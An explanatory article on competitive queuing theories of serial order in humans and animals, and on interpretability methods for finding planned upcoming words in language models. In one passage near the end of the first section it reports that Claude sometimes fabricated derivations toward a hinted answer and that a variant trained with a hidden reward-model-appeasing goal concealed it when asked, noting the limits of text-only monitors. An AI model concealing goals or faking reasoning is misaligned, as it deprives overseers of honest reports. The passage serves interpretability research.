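# Competitive queuing and the search for planning in language models

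## The problem of serial order, and how a language model writes

Competitive queuing is a family of theories about how people and animals produce sequences, such as spoken phrases, typed words or runs of notes on a piano. In these theories, all the items of a planned sequence are active at the same time. The most active item comes out first, and the system then inhibits it so that the next strongest can follow. Psychologists developed the idea to explain behavior, but researchers can also apply it to language models. A language model is a program that continues text one word or piece of a word at a time. Researchers can ask whether the later words of a phrase are already active inside a model, as they may be in a speaker, when it produces the first word, and in what order of strength.

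A preacher saying "The Lord is a loving shepherd" who has reached the word "a" may have both "loving" and "shepherd" ready, with "loving" more strongly activated. Or the preacher may have only habits, one leading from "a" to "loving" and another from "loving" to "shepherd". The spoken sentence is the same either way, so the evidence has to come from mistakes, timing, or measurements inside the speaker.

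### Lashley's case against chaining

For the first half of the 20th century, American psychologists usually explained serial order in terms of habits. Their theory, associative chaining, was that each item, once produced, triggers the next. *The problem of serial order in behavior* (Rosenbaum, Cohen and colleagues, 2007) describes a version in which each movement causes a sensation that sets off the next movement. Terrace, in *The Comparative Psychology of Serially Organized Behavior*, compares this to driving back to a hotel in a strange town by turning left at the post office, right at the bank and right again at the gas station. The driver doesn't need to picture the whole route, because each correct turn brings the next landmark into view. The behaviorist B. F. Skinner thought that all serial behavior, from tying a shoelace to producing a grammatical sentence, was made up of links of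 this kind.

Karl Lashley, a neurophysiologist at Harvard, attacked this view in a 1951 paper. Rosenbaum and colleagues describe three main lines of evidence in his argument. Movements can continue when sensory feedback is interrupted. Some sequences run too fast for feedback from one element to trigger the next. And errors in behavior suggest internal plans for what will come later.

The best-known argument is from speed. Harvard University's short biography *Karl Lashley* gives the example of a pianist, whose nerve signals do not have time to travel to the brain and back between notes. Typing speeds show how short the gaps between movements can be. In *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, Grudin (1983) recorded six professional typists copying magazine articles, and the fastest reached 90 words a minute. At five characters to the word, that is one keystroke every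 133 milliseconds on average.

This argument rules out only a chain that runs through the senses. A chain could also run entirely inside the brain, with the command for one movement triggering the command for the next without feedback from the fingers. Against that version, Lashley used a sentence that begins "The mill-wright on my right thinks it right" and goes on to use "rite", "right" and "write". The same sound occurs six times, and a different word follows it each time. If the sound alone triggered the next word, the speaker would have no way to choose among the six. Lashley concluded that some state spanning the whole sentence must settle what each occurrence means, and that plans are therefore hierarchical, with larger units governing smaller ones. Chaining can still explain this example if context is built into the links, so that "right" after "my" and "right" after "it" count as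 separate units, but this requires a great many units.

Speech errors are harder to explain if each word has to trigger the next. The Oxford clergyman William Spooner supposedly once told a congregation that "the Lord is a shoving leopard" when he meant "a loving shepherd". The "sh" comes from a word he had not reached yet, and the "l" of "loving" turns up where the "sh" should have been. If "loving" has to come out before anything triggers "shepherd", the early "sh" has no source. In Scientific American's *Accidental mix-ups of sounds reveal how the brain produces speech*, the linguist Karen Stollznow draws the usual conclusion that people plan several words ahead, and that the sounds of neighboring words are active together and sometimes interfere.

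Spooner almost certainly never said most of these things. Stollznow credits many of them to students and newspaper humorists, and the University of Pennsylvania course notes *Language Production and Perception* also mark them as apocryphal. The argument does not depend on them, because linguists have since collected many real slips, and typists leave a record of errors that anyone can count. A transposition error is a correct item of the sequence in the wrong position, as in "hte" for "the". In Grudin's data, such swaps made up only 3 to 11 percent of each professional's errors and 4 percent of the errors in a group of beginners. Some of the swaps may also arise very late, when the finger for the later letter reaches its key first. But even then the two keystrokes must have been under way together, which a strict chain does not allow.

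Lashley proposed that the responses in a sequence are all active in parallel before any is produced, and that a separate scheme for the action puts them in order. He was writing about people, but Terrace extended the critique to animals with a task that provides no external cues for chaining. A monkey sees seven photographs at once, in a new arrangement on every trial, and has to touch them in a fixed order. Nothing on the screen changes after a correct touch to show which photograph comes next, and the chance of guessing the whole order is 1 in 5,040. Monkeys learn such lists, and tests on pairs of items show that they also learn each item's position in the list.

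The "shoving leopard" requires "shepherd" to be active early, but it could be as active as "loving" or much less so. If everything is active at once, something still has to make the items come out in the right order. Competitive queuing is one answer. *A Dynamical Model of Hierarchical Selection and Coordination in Speech Planning* (Tilsen, 2013) describes plans that differ in activation, which the speaker selects in order through a competition that only one can win at a time. In speech, unlike in a language model, even the output overlaps. Tilsen notes that in the syllable "pa", the lips start to close for the "p" within about 50 milliseconds of the tongue starting to move for the "a".

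### How a transformer writes the same sentence

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A program first cuts the text into tokens, the units that the model reads and produces. Each token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Suppose that each word of "The Lord is a loving shepherd" is one token and that the model has received the first four, "The", "Lord", "is" and "a". A lookup table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long.

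These vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The vector for one token position after a given layer is called a hidden state, so a model with 40 layers has 160 of them for these four tokens. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier positions. It computes a "query" vector from the current position, and a "key" and a "value" vector from every position up to and including the current one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value goes into the sum that the layer adds to the current vector. The second part, a small network that works on one position at a time, transforms the result and adds its output to the vector. Attention never uses later positions, so the hidden states at "is" can depend on "The" and "Lord" but not on "a". The model keeps the keys and values of earlier positions in memory so that it does not have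 to recompute them at every step.

To choose the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the final position, here "a", and its output layer turns that vector into one score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The user or developer sets the temperature $T$, and a low value concentrates the probability on the top scores. Suppose the vocabulary held only "loving", "shepherd" and "jealous", with scores of 3, 2 and 1. At $T = 1$, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent. The program then samples, drawing one token at random in these proportions. If it draws "loving", that becomes the fifth token in the text. The model passes it through the layers, where attention uses the stored keys and values of the first four tokens, and computes scores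 for the sixth. The loop repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

Seen from outside, this is a chain in which every output becomes part of the stimulus for the next, much as Skinner would have had it. Two of Lashley's arguments therefore don't apply to a language model. Speed is irrelevant because each step begins only after the previous one has finished. Context is no problem either, because the stimulus at each step is the whole text so far and not just the last word, so a model can handle the sentence about the mill-wright without holding any later word in advance. Lashley's interest in errors still applies, and researchers can now also measure what happens inside the system, which was hardly possible in 1951.

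Once the program has drawn a token, it discards the softmax scores and passes only the token and the stored keys and values to the next step. If "shepherd" is active at "a" as a word for later, then either the keys and values stored there carry a trace of it that later positions can use, or the model works it out again each time. The stored vectors depend only on the text so far, so two runs over the same four tokens produce the same hidden states. The model therefore cannot have chosen "shepherd" over "father" at random when it processed "a", though its state there can make one of them more likely.

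Training gives some reason to expect such states. Developers train the model to predict the next token at every position, but later positions draw on earlier ones through attention. When the training procedure corrects the model's prediction of "shepherd", the correction also reaches the computations at "a" and "Lord", so it can favor hidden states that are useful only later. Whether this happens to any interesting degree is an empirical question. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that the company's model prepared rhymes in advance when writing verse, although the researchers had assumed it wrote with little forethought until the end of the line.

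### Reading a hidden state, and testing whether the model uses it

Asking a language model how it works is unreliable. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But when they examined the model's internal computation, they found two parallel paths, one estimating the approximate sum and the other computing its last digit. Evidence of how a model works has to come from its hidden states, which researchers have several tools for examining.

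A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a chosen piece of information from hidden states. To look for upcoming words, a researcher might collect the hidden states at one position from many thousands of sentences, label each with the word that came two places later, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. Accuracy above a sensible baseline means the states contain information about the later word.

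The logit lens needs no training. It takes a hidden state from a middle layer and puts it straight through the model's own output layer, skipping the remaining layers, which gives a ranking of the whole vocabulary at that depth. The output layer fits the last layer's states and may garble earlier ones. The lens also ranks candidates for the next token, which makes it hard to tell whether two words are competing for one place or queued for successive places. In the running example, "shepherd" could rank high at "a" because the model is about to write "The Lord is a shepherd", without "loving".

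In activation patching, the researcher replaces a hidden state with one from another run and checks whether the output changes. For example, one could run the model on "The nurse is a", copy a middle-layer state at "a" into a run on "The Lord is a", and see whether the sentence still tends to end in "shepherd". Steering is a cruder intervention in which the researcher adds a vector to a hidden state to push the output in a chosen direction. The vector is often the average difference between hidden states from two contrasting sets of texts.

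Sparse features come from an auxiliary model that splits a hidden state $h$ into parts:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and the auxiliary model is trained to keep nearly all the strengths $a_i$ at zero for any given state. The remaining directions mostly represent one concept each, which makes them convenient for steering. Claude normally declines to answer questions about people it has no information on, such as the fictitious Michael Batkin. When Anthropic's researchers switched on the features for a known answer, Claude said quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

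Probes and the logit lens show that information can be read from a model's states, but not that the model uses it. "Lord" makes "shepherd" more likely in English, and attention copies information about "Lord" into the states that follow. A probe trained on enough sentences could therefore learn to predict "shepherd" from the state at "a", even if the model made no use of that information. To show that the model uses information, someone has to change it and find that the output changes too. Anthropic's researchers did this with a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found features for Texas active on the way to the answer, "Austin", and when they swapped in the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". Interventions can mislead too, since a state copied whole from another run brings along everything else it contains. Anthropic also says that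 its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and that tracing a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours.

Hidden lookahead matters because a goal can shape a text before the text mentions it. In one of Anthropic's examples, researchers gave Claude a hard math problem and a hint at the answer. The model sometimes worked backward, finding intermediate steps that would lead to the hinted result, though the output looked like an ordinary derivation. In another experiment, researchers trained a variant of Claude to pursue a hidden goal of appeasing the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The variant tended not to disclose this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features for it. Such a goal need not involve any particular upcoming word, so detecting queued words would not automatically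 expose it. Still, a monitor that reads only the text can't detect a goal until the text reveals it, if it ever does, and a dependable trace in the hidden states could allow earlier detection.

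## How competitive queuing models turn a parallel plan into a sequence

All competitive queuing models repeatedly choose the most active item, produce it and then inhibit it. They differ mostly in what sets each item's activation, and so in their explanation of why "loving" is more active than "shepherd" when the preacher reaches "a".

### From Grossberg to Bullock

Stephen Grossberg built the first neural network of this kind in 1978 as a model of working memory, the short-term store that lets a person hear a list and repeat it. Kazerounian and Grossberg (2014) describe the design in *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items stored*. Each item has its own group of cells, and the groups' relative activity encodes the order of the list. After the list "1-2-3", the cells for "1" are the most active and those for "3" the least. The same cells can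 hold "3-2-1" with the strengths reversed. To recall the list, the network sends a uniform signal to all the groups. The most active group responds fastest and then inhibits itself, so it doesn't respond again.

Grossberg derived this design from two requirements. First, adding an item must not change the ratios among the strengths of the items already stored. Otherwise, learning the word "myself" might damage someone's existing memory of "my". Second, total activity must stay within a fixed ceiling, however many items the store holds. Grossberg proved that these requirements together limit how long a list the store can hold in order. In longer lists, the last items become stronger than the middle ones and come out too early. He put the limit at about four items without help from long-term memory, and the psychologist Nelson Cowan later reached a similar figure from experiments.

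The name came from George Houghton, whose 1990 model applied the idea to speech production. Two years later, Neil Burgess and Graham Hitch used it in a model of verbal short-term memory in which a changing context signal marks the current position in the list. Burgess extended this model to rehearsal and to lists of unfamiliar words in *A solvable connectionist model of immediate recall of ordered lists*. Page and Norris (1998), in *The primacy model*, simplified the mechanism to a fixed gradient, a noisy choice of the most active item, and suppression of the item chosen.

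By 2003, the theory had become a general account of fluent action, with versions for handwriting, melody and grammatical speech (Bullock, 2003, *Adaptive neural models of queuing and timing in fluent action*). Bullock also describes Brad Rhodes's model of practice, in which the cerebellum learns a familiar sequence and loads the strengths of all its items into the frontal cortex at once, so the person no longer has to assemble the plan item by item. In *Memory for serial order across domains*, Hurlstone, Hitch and Baddeley (2013) proposed that competitive queuing controls verbal, visual and spatial sequences alike, but acknowledged that there was no direct evidence yet of how the brain represents order in visual sequences.

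### The three layers

The full form of the theory has three layers. The first carries the context signal, a pattern of activity that changes as a list is presented and goes through the same changes again at recall. Burgess uses a row of nodes in which a block of six is active, and the block moves one node to the right with each item. In a list of four items, A, B, C and D, A forms connections with the six nodes active when it arrives. B forms connections with the next block, which shares five of its six nodes with the first. At recall, the block returns to its starting position and moves along the row again.

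The second layer, the planning layer, has a node for every possible item. Because the blocks overlap, the block for the first position activates A most, B a little less and C less again, so the whole plan is active in parallel. Let $c_j(t)$ be the activity of context node $j$ at step $t$, $w_{ij}$ the strength of its connection to item $i$, and $s_i(t)$ the suppression still acting on that item. The item's activation is then

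$$a_i(t) = \sum_j w_{ij}\,c_j(t) - s_i(t)$$

The third layer, the choice layer, receives a copy of these activations. Each node there excites itself and inhibits all the others, so a small lead grows until only one node remains active. Simulations often skip this contest and simply take the largest value, after adding some noise:

$$k(t) = \arg\max_i \,\bigl[a_i(t) + \eta_i(t)\bigr], \qquad \eta_i(t) \sim N(0,\sigma^2)$$

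Here $k(t)$ is the winner, and $\eta_i(t)$ is noise drawn separately for each item from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Without this noise, Burgess's model makes no errors.

The winner produces its output and sends inhibition back to its own node in the planning layer:

$$s_k(t+1) = S, \qquad s_i(t+1) = \delta\, s_i(t) \quad \text{for } i \neq k$$

$S$ is large enough to take the item out of the competition, and $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of earlier suppression that remains after each step. Burgess sets $S$ at 2 and lets the suppression fade by a quarter each second. Once the item is suppressed, the cycle starts again with the remaining items.

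The choice layer is separate because if the items inhibited one another inside the planning layer, the first competition would suppress the rest of the plan. In Burgess's model the item nodes do compete with one another directly, but this works because the context signal reactivates them at every step.

Some models leave out the context layer during recall. Their planning layer starts with a primacy gradient, in which the first item is the most active and each later one is less active, and this gradient then stays fixed. Hurlstone, in *Serial Recall*, calls this a static mechanism and the moving context a dynamic one. Only suppression moves the sequence forward when the gradient is static, so without it the model would keep producing A. A moving context makes B the strongest item at the second position even without suppression, so suppression mainly prevents repeats.

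### Four items with noise

Suppose that the gradient is static, that A, B, C and D have activations of 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, and that the noise on each has a standard deviation of 0.1. Each item has about 80 percent of the strength of the one before. The difference between two independent noise terms has a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.141. For B to beat A, the noise has to overcome a gap of 0.20:

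$$P(\text{B beats A}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{1.00 - 0.80}{0.1\sqrt{2}}\right) = \Phi(-1.41) \approx 0.08$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. C and D are only 0.13 apart, and the same formula gives $\Phi(-0.92)$, or about 18 percent. For B and C the chance is 13 percent. C beats A only about once in 200 comparisons.

The most common transposition errors are swaps between neighbors, and they become more frequent toward the end of the list because the constant ratio of 0.8 makes the activation gaps shrink from one pair to the next. With equal gaps, every pair of neighbors would be equally likely to swap. If the model adds new noise at each choice, it produces the whole list in the right order about 65 percent of the time.

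When several items compete, no simple formula gives an item's exact chance of winning. Burgess estimates it with softmax, the function that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, and sets the temperature to three-quarters of the noise's standard deviation. For A against B in this example, the estimate is 6.5 percent, compared with a true figure of 7.9 percent.

Now suppose that A comes out correctly and C then beats B. The system suppresses C, which leaves B at 0.80 and D at 0.51. B wins this contest about 98 percent of the time, so the sequence usually continues A-C-B. In a chain, C would trigger D, giving A-C-D. Rhodes, Bullock and colleagues (2003), in *Learning and production of movement sequences*, illustrate the difference with the letters RXKHZB. People who begin "RXH" are much more likely to go back to the K than to go on to the Z. Psychologists call going back a fill-in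 error, because the person fills in the skipped item, and call going on an infill error.

This is one of the better arguments for competitive queuing over chaining, but the worked example overstates the effect. It gives 49 fill-ins for every infill, while the ratio in typical experiments is about two to one, according to Hurlstone. Some of the gap probably comes from people who have forgotten B altogether and can only go on to D. Position codes, described in the next part, may explain more of it.

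Grossberg's ceiling on total activity adds another complication. In the normalized models that Bullock favors, when an item leaves the queue, the remaining items absorb its activity. If the total in the example stays at 2.95, then B, C and D rise to 1.21, 0.97 and 0.77 once A has gone, and the gaps between them widen. By the third choice, the chance that D beats C has dropped from 18 percent to about 1 percent. In people, accuracy instead falls through most of the list and recovers slightly at the end. The problem goes away if the noise is already present in the stored strengths, because rescaling then enlarges the noise along with the gaps. A normalized model therefore has to specify where the noise enters as well as how large it is. Normalization also makes each item start out weaker in a long plan than in a short one, so Bullock expects people to take longer to begin a longer sequence,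 at least until they have practiced it.

### Where the gradient comes from

The simplest way to give the items different activations is with a start signal that is strongest for the first item and weaker for each one after that. Memory stores each item with a strength proportional to the signal when the item arrives. Turning the signal on again at recall activates all the items at once, in the same proportions. If the signal keeps 80 percent of its strength from one item to the next, the activations are 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51, as in the example.

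Other models get a primacy gradient from the way memory takes in a list. In one by Simon Farrell and Stephan Lewandowsky, memory stores each item more strongly the less it resembles what is already there. Every new item has something in common with earlier ones, so each is stored a little more weakly than the one before. Burgess's model gets a similar effect by suppressing each item when it is presented as well as when the model produces it. The first item has had the most time to recover when recall begins. In a list of seven digits, suppression on the first digit has fallen from 2 to about 1.2 by then, while the last digit still has the full 2. Burgess says this recovery would be enough to store the order even without the context signal.

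Richard Henson's start-end model combines a start signal that fades across the list with an end signal that grows. Together they mark each item's position, and positions near either end are easier to tell apart than those in the middle. One difficulty is that the end signal has to grow before the list ends, so the system needs some estimate of the list's length. Hurlstone favors a model he helped develop, called BUMP, in which a population of oscillators tracks the rhythm of the incoming speech. He says this solves the problem of anticipating where a list starts and ends.

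Burgess's moving block is an example of the third source, overlapping position codes. The block for the first position shares all six of its nodes with the code for A, five with B's, four with C's and three with D's. Leaving aside the other inputs in the model, this gives relative strengths of 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 and 0.50. Before the first response, these are almost the same as the strengths from a decaying start signal, so measuring a plan only once, before it starts, is unlikely to distinguish the two sources. They differ clearly only after A has been produced. With a static gradient, B stays at 0.80 and wins because A is no longer competing, whereas a moving block raises B to 1.00 and C to 0.83.

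#### Why several models use both

Suppose again that C has taken B's place. When the context signal reaches the third position, B and D are each one position away, so their codes overlap equally with the current one. Storing each item with such a code, called position marking, therefore predicts A-C-B and A-C-D equally often. The static gradient predicts A-C-B almost every time. A mixture of the two predicts a ratio in between, as with the observed ratio of two to one.

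Position marking also explains errors that a primacy gradient can't. When people mistakenly recall an item from the previous list, they tend to put it in the position it had there. When they hear nine digits in three groups of three and recall a digit in the wrong group, they tend to keep its position within the group. The gradient only makes some items stronger than others, so it has no code for "second" that two lists or two groups could share.

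Hurlstone concludes that verbal recall needs a primacy gradient, position marking and response suppression, and notes that this combination also best fits the timing of errors. In Henson's model, the start signal that forms half of the position code already supplies a primacy gradient, while later versions of the Burgess and Hitch model add a separate one. The combination has more parts than one would like, but each simpler version fails on a common type of error.

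Repeated items are a problem for any scheme with one node and one strength per item. In the list A-B-A-C, the node for A would have to be first and third in the queue at the same time. Kazerounian and Grossberg describe an extension that stores an item together with its rank in the list, so the item can appear more than once. Any theory of sentences needs a similar mechanism, since words like "the" and "a" recur often.

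### Chains that also look ahead

Each rival theory predicts what is active before the first response. In the simplest form of associative chaining, a start marker triggers A, A triggers B, and so on, so only A should be active at first. Such a chain cannot put an earlier item in a later item's position, and it should break down when a link fails, whereas people often recover after a mistake.

Later chaining models also link items that are not neighbors. The links weaken with distance, and backward links are weaker than forward ones. The start marker now activates A strongly, B less and C less again, so these chains also begin with graded parallel activity. After A-C, they still tend to wrongly produce D (an infill) instead of B (a fill-in), because the forward link from C to D is stronger than the backward link from C to B. Alec Solway, Bennet Murdock and Michael Kahana did find more infills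 than fill-ins in a reanalysis of four experiments. But the lists were 10 to 19 words long, and people could leave out words without penalty, so Hurlstone treats the result as a boundary case.

The most developed recent alternative is Gordon Logan's context retrieval and updating theory, or CRU, which he set out in 2021 in *Serial order in perception, memory, and action*. Logan gave the same participants three tasks with the same materials: reporting a briefly shown string of letters, recalling a string from memory, and copying one on a keyboard. He then fitted a single model to all three. CRU in its original form has no position codes. It stores each item with a context made of fading traces of the items before it, and updates that context by the rule

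$$\mathbf{c}_{N+1} = \beta\,\mathbf{r}_N + \rho\,\mathbf{c}_N$$

where $\mathbf{c}_N$ is the context at item $N$, $\mathbf{r}_N$ is a vector for the item itself, and $\beta$ is the weight on the new item. If no item repeats, $\rho = \sqrt{1-\beta^2}$, which keeps every context vector at length 1. The context starts as a cue for the list as a whole. At recall, the model compares the current context with all the stored ones, and the similarities set the speeds of a race among the items. It then adds the winner to the current context and runs the race again.

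*Serial Order Depends on Item-Dependent and Item-Independent Contexts* (Logan and Cox, 2023) uses $\beta = 0.6$ for illustration, which gives $\rho = 0.8$. When recall begins, the context contains only the list cue, and its similarity to the contexts stored with A, B, C and D is 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 and 0.51. These values match the activations in the worked example, so a competitive queue and CRU can look identical before the first response.

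They differ once A has been produced. The updated context matches B's stored context perfectly, while A and C each have a similarity of 0.80 and D has 0.64. CRU's basic equations contain no suppression, so A remains as active as C. After the error A-C, the similarity is 0.87 for D and 0.80 for B, which makes the infill (A-C-D) more likely.

The table gives the strengths of A, B, C and D in five schemes without noise, scaled so that a perfect match or a direct link counts as 1.00. Backward links in the chain are 80 percent as strong as forward ones. A dash marks an item that is no longer in the competition.

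| Scheme | Before the first response | After A | After A, then C in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static primacy gradient with suppression | 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | –, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | B 0.80, D 0.51 |
| Moving block with suppression | 1.00, 0.83, 0.67, 0.50 | –, 1.00, 0.83, 0.67 | B 0.83, D 0.83 |
| Simple chain | 1.00, 0, 0, 0 | –, 1.00, 0, 0 | B 0, D 1.00 |
| Chain with remote links | 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | –, 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 | B 0.80, D 1.00 |
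| CRU | 1.00, 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 | 0.80, 1.00, 0.80, 0.64 | B 0.80, D 0.87 |

Osth and Hurlstone (2023), in *Do item-dependent context representations underlie serial order in cognition?*, tested CRU on three findings that had led many psychologists to adopt position codes. The first finding comes from lists that alternate between letters that sound alike and letters that don't. People confuse the similar letters but still recall the others well. A chaining model has trouble explaining this because every second letter is cued by a confusable one. CRU reproduced the pattern once the simulation allowed confusions to occur when the model produces a letter, after it has retrieved the right one.

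The other two findings concerned errors in which an item keeps its position but moves to another list or another group. To allow intrusions from a previous list, Osth and Hurlstone gave the model a memory of that list. The model then tended to switch to the old list and continue with it, which people rarely do. Osth and Hurlstone found no version that reproduced the errors between groups, and they recommended adding position codes or an approximation of them.

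Logan and Cox conceded much of this. They agreed that no reasonable change to CRU would explain the errors between groups, and suggested that people use position codes on some trials and item-based contexts on others. But they rejected the claim that CRU is a chain, because CRU retrieves items by the similarity of whole contexts and has no links from one item to the next. They also found a mistake in Logan's treatment of fill-ins. He had proposed that people mix the original list cue back into the context after skipping an item, but his program added it at every response. In the example above, a weight of 0.25 on the list cue is enough to put B ahead of D, by 0.86 to 0.84. When Logan and Cox refitted two experiments with 24 people each, the corrected model produced more fill-ins than infills, though still fewer fill-ins than the participants did.

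After this exchange, CRU remains a plausible account of some recall, but no longer a complete replacement for position codes. It is also the main rival account to consider in a language model, because the model likewise chooses each token using a record of everything before it.

### Networks, slots and resampling

In many recurrent neural networks, the items of a well-learned sequence are never active together. Bullock describes how such a network passes through a series of internal states, each of which activates only the current item and helps produce the next state. Before the first response, the network's item activity should look like that of a simple chain, even though its internal state carries far more context.

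Matthew Botvinick and David Plaut proposed a different kind of recurrent network in *Short-term memory for serial order* (2006). Their network holds the whole list in a sustained pattern of activity before the first response, but its units respond to combinations of item and position, such as B in second place. B has no strength of its own to compare with C's. A decoder trained to recognize B in second place might fail to recognize it in fourth. The boundary of the theory is not sharp, since Hurlstone still counts this network among the competitive queuing models with a dynamic gradient.

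Slot coding gives each position its own part of the representation, like a row of numbered boxes that the system reads in turn. Every item can be present at full strength from the start, because the order is stored in which box holds which item. Franklin Henry and Donald Rogers proposed a related idea, the "memory drum," in 1960. Rhodes and colleagues describe it as a stored program that works like a rotating drum and turns more slowly for complex movements. Its prediction that all parts of a sequence should speed up or slow down together proved wrong. Slots alone don't explain why neighboring items would change places more often than distant ones. Assuming that the system sometimes reads an adjacent box would explain it, but would also make the scheme similar to overlapping position codes.

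Resampling models come from research on free recall, in which people may name the items in any order. Davelaar (2007), in *Sequential retrieval and inhibition of parallel (re)activated representations*, compared them with competitive queuing in simulated neural networks. Both types activate many items in parallel and select the strongest, so they make the same prediction before the first response. After a response, a competitive queue inhibits the chosen item's activation in the plan, while a resampling model leaves that activation alone and inhibits the item only at the point of selection. Competitive queuing has better explained the types of error in serial recall, but the resampling model better explained the pauses between responses in free recall. The difference between the two shrank when suppression wore off with time.

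### The signatures of a competitive queue

A system that produces sequences by competitive queuing should show five signatures:

1. Several upcoming items are active in parallel before the first response. This excludes a simple chain and the recurrent networks that activate one item at a time, but almost no other rival.
2. The items form an activation gradient, with earlier ones stronger. If the noise is already in the plan, the gradient before an error should match the order that the system goes on to produce and not the correct one. Slot coding doesn't require a gradient, though CRU and chains with remote links can begin with the same one.
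3. An item's activation in the plan falls below that of the waiting items once the system has produced it. In the basic form of CRU it stays level with the item after next, and in a resampling model only its access to selection changes.
4. Errors are mostly exchanges between neighbors, and an item that the system has skipped tends to come next.
5. The representation of an item is the same wherever it falls in the sequence, with its order carried by its strength or by a separate position code. A decoder trained on an item in one position should therefore recognize it in another, which a network that mixes item and position gives no reason to expect.

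## Evidence from human errors and reaction times

Most of the behavioral evidence for competitive queuing comes from serial recall, a task in which people see or hear a list once and then try to reproduce it in order. The lists often contain six to nine letters, digits or locations on a screen, enough to cause mistakes. Each response shows which item won the competition, but researchers have to infer the activations behind it.

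### Errors in serial recall

Accuracy falls through a list and recovers slightly at the end, even when the items are not words. Hurlstone reports the same curve for unfamiliar faces, abstract patterns and sounds from different places. An activation gradient can produce this curve, but so can position codes, because an item at either end of the list has close neighbors on only one side. The curve is therefore weak evidence for a gradient.

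When people produce an item in the wrong position, it is usually one place away from the right one. Errors of two places are rarer, and errors of three are rarer still. Items appear too early about as often as too late. A noisy competitive queue should produce this clustering, but so should any scheme in which neighboring positions resemble each other, including one with slots that the system sometimes misreads.

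Fill-in errors are more informative because they are evidence against chaining. People also show the two-to-one preference for going back to a skipped item when they recall locations and faces, and at least one monkey prefers to go back too. Hurlstone (2017), in *Modelling spatial immediate serial recall performance in a macaque (Macaca mulatta)*, analyzed data that Matthew Botvinick and colleagues had collected from a rhesus macaque. The monkey watched three or four squares in a three-by-three grid light up one at a time, then used a joystick to move a cursor to the same squares in the same order. It made 46 fill-ins and 10 infills. Its transpositions were mostly between neighbors, and it rarely chose a square twice. Unlike people, it did worse on the last item than on the one before.

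The monkey also made errors that suggest position codes. In lists of four, it wrongly chose a square from the previous trial 157 times. In 51 of those errors (32.5 percent, against 25 percent by chance), the square had the same position in the list as before. The excess is modest and comes from one animal, but a monkey cannot rehearse a list in words. Hurlstone fitted a competitive queuing model with a primacy gradient, position marking and response suppression to the monkey's data, and the fit became much worse when he removed any of the three.

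The main behavioral evidence for response suppression is that people rarely repeat themselves. In verbal recall, only about 2 to 5 percent of responses repeat an item the person has already produced. *How Is the Serial Order of a Spatial Sequence Represented?* (Hurlstone and Hitch, 2015) reports a rate of about 1 percent when people clicked on a sequence of locations and could choose the same location again. Someone clicking at random seven times among nine locations would repeat an earlier choice on about 28 percent of clicks. In lists of seven, the repeats were four to five places apart on average, compared with fewer than three for two positions picked at random. Suppression that wears off with time would explain this spacing, but there is also evidence against that explanation.

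Richard Henson found that people were extremely poor at recalling the second occurrence of an item in a list, even though they detected the repetition with 85 percent accuracy. This suggests that people don't avoid repeats simply because they know that a list contains none. If they were avoiding repeats on purpose, they should have stopped once they had noticed one in the list.

The basic form of CRU, Logan's context retrieval theory, has trouble explaining these results, because without suppression it should repeat A as often as it skips to C. A resampling model avoids this problem by blocking A at selection. The errors therefore show that something stops an item from being selected twice, but not that its activation in the plan has fallen.

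### How long a misplaced item takes

Hurlstone and Hitch compared five models of the plan. Three relied on position marking, either alone, with response suppression, or with noise that grows during recall. The fourth combined a primacy gradient with suppression, and the fifth combined the gradient, position marking and suppression. All five reproduced the clustering of errors and the usual pattern of accuracy, except that position marking alone produced an accuracy curve that was too symmetrical. The models predicted different recall times for misplaced items.

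To get these predictions, Hurlstone and Hitch gave each item the starting activation each model specified. They then simulated the competition in the choice layer, adding a little noise at each step, until one item reached a threshold. They used the number of steps as the response time. In all five models, an item that comes out too early is slow because it starts out weaker than its rivals and needs the noise to overtake them. The further ahead it jumps, the more rivals it has to overtake.

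The models predict different reaction times for items recalled too late. Suppose someone recalling A-B-C-D produces B and C first, then A. With a static gradient and suppression, A has an activation of 1.00 and its only competitor is D at 0.51, so A should be recalled quickly, and faster than if it had come second, when C was still competing. With position codes alone, the signal for the third position activates C most and A much less, so A should be recalled slowly, and more slowly the later it comes. If the plan combines a gradient with position codes, the two effects roughly cancel out, so the length of the delay should have little effect on reaction time.

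Hurlstone and Hitch tested these predictions in three experiments with 20, 20 and 52 people. In the first two, seven of nine possible squares appeared one at a time for half a second each, and the participants then clicked on the locations in order. Some sequences in the first experiment had a longer pause after the fourth location, which split them into groups of four and three. In half of the second experiment, people had to judge two digits as odd or even before recalling the locations, which produced more errors to analyze. In the third, nine squares stayed on the screen and lit up in turn, and half of the participants saw them in three groups of three.

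Each person did 80 trials with each type of sequence they saw. People respond more slowly early in a list, where most premature responses also occur. Hurlstone and Hitch therefore subtracted each person's average time at each position before measuring the effect of displacement. They left out repeated items. The table shows the change in response time for each additional position an item had moved.

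| Experiment and condition | Change per position too early | Change per position too late |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no groups | +169 ms | −4 ms |
| 1, groups of four and three | +121 ms | +2 ms |
| 2, no digit task | +152 ms | +57 ms |
| 2, digit task | +90 ms | +30 ms |
| 3, no groups | +213 ms | +19 ms |
| 3, groups of three | +148 ms | +5 ms |

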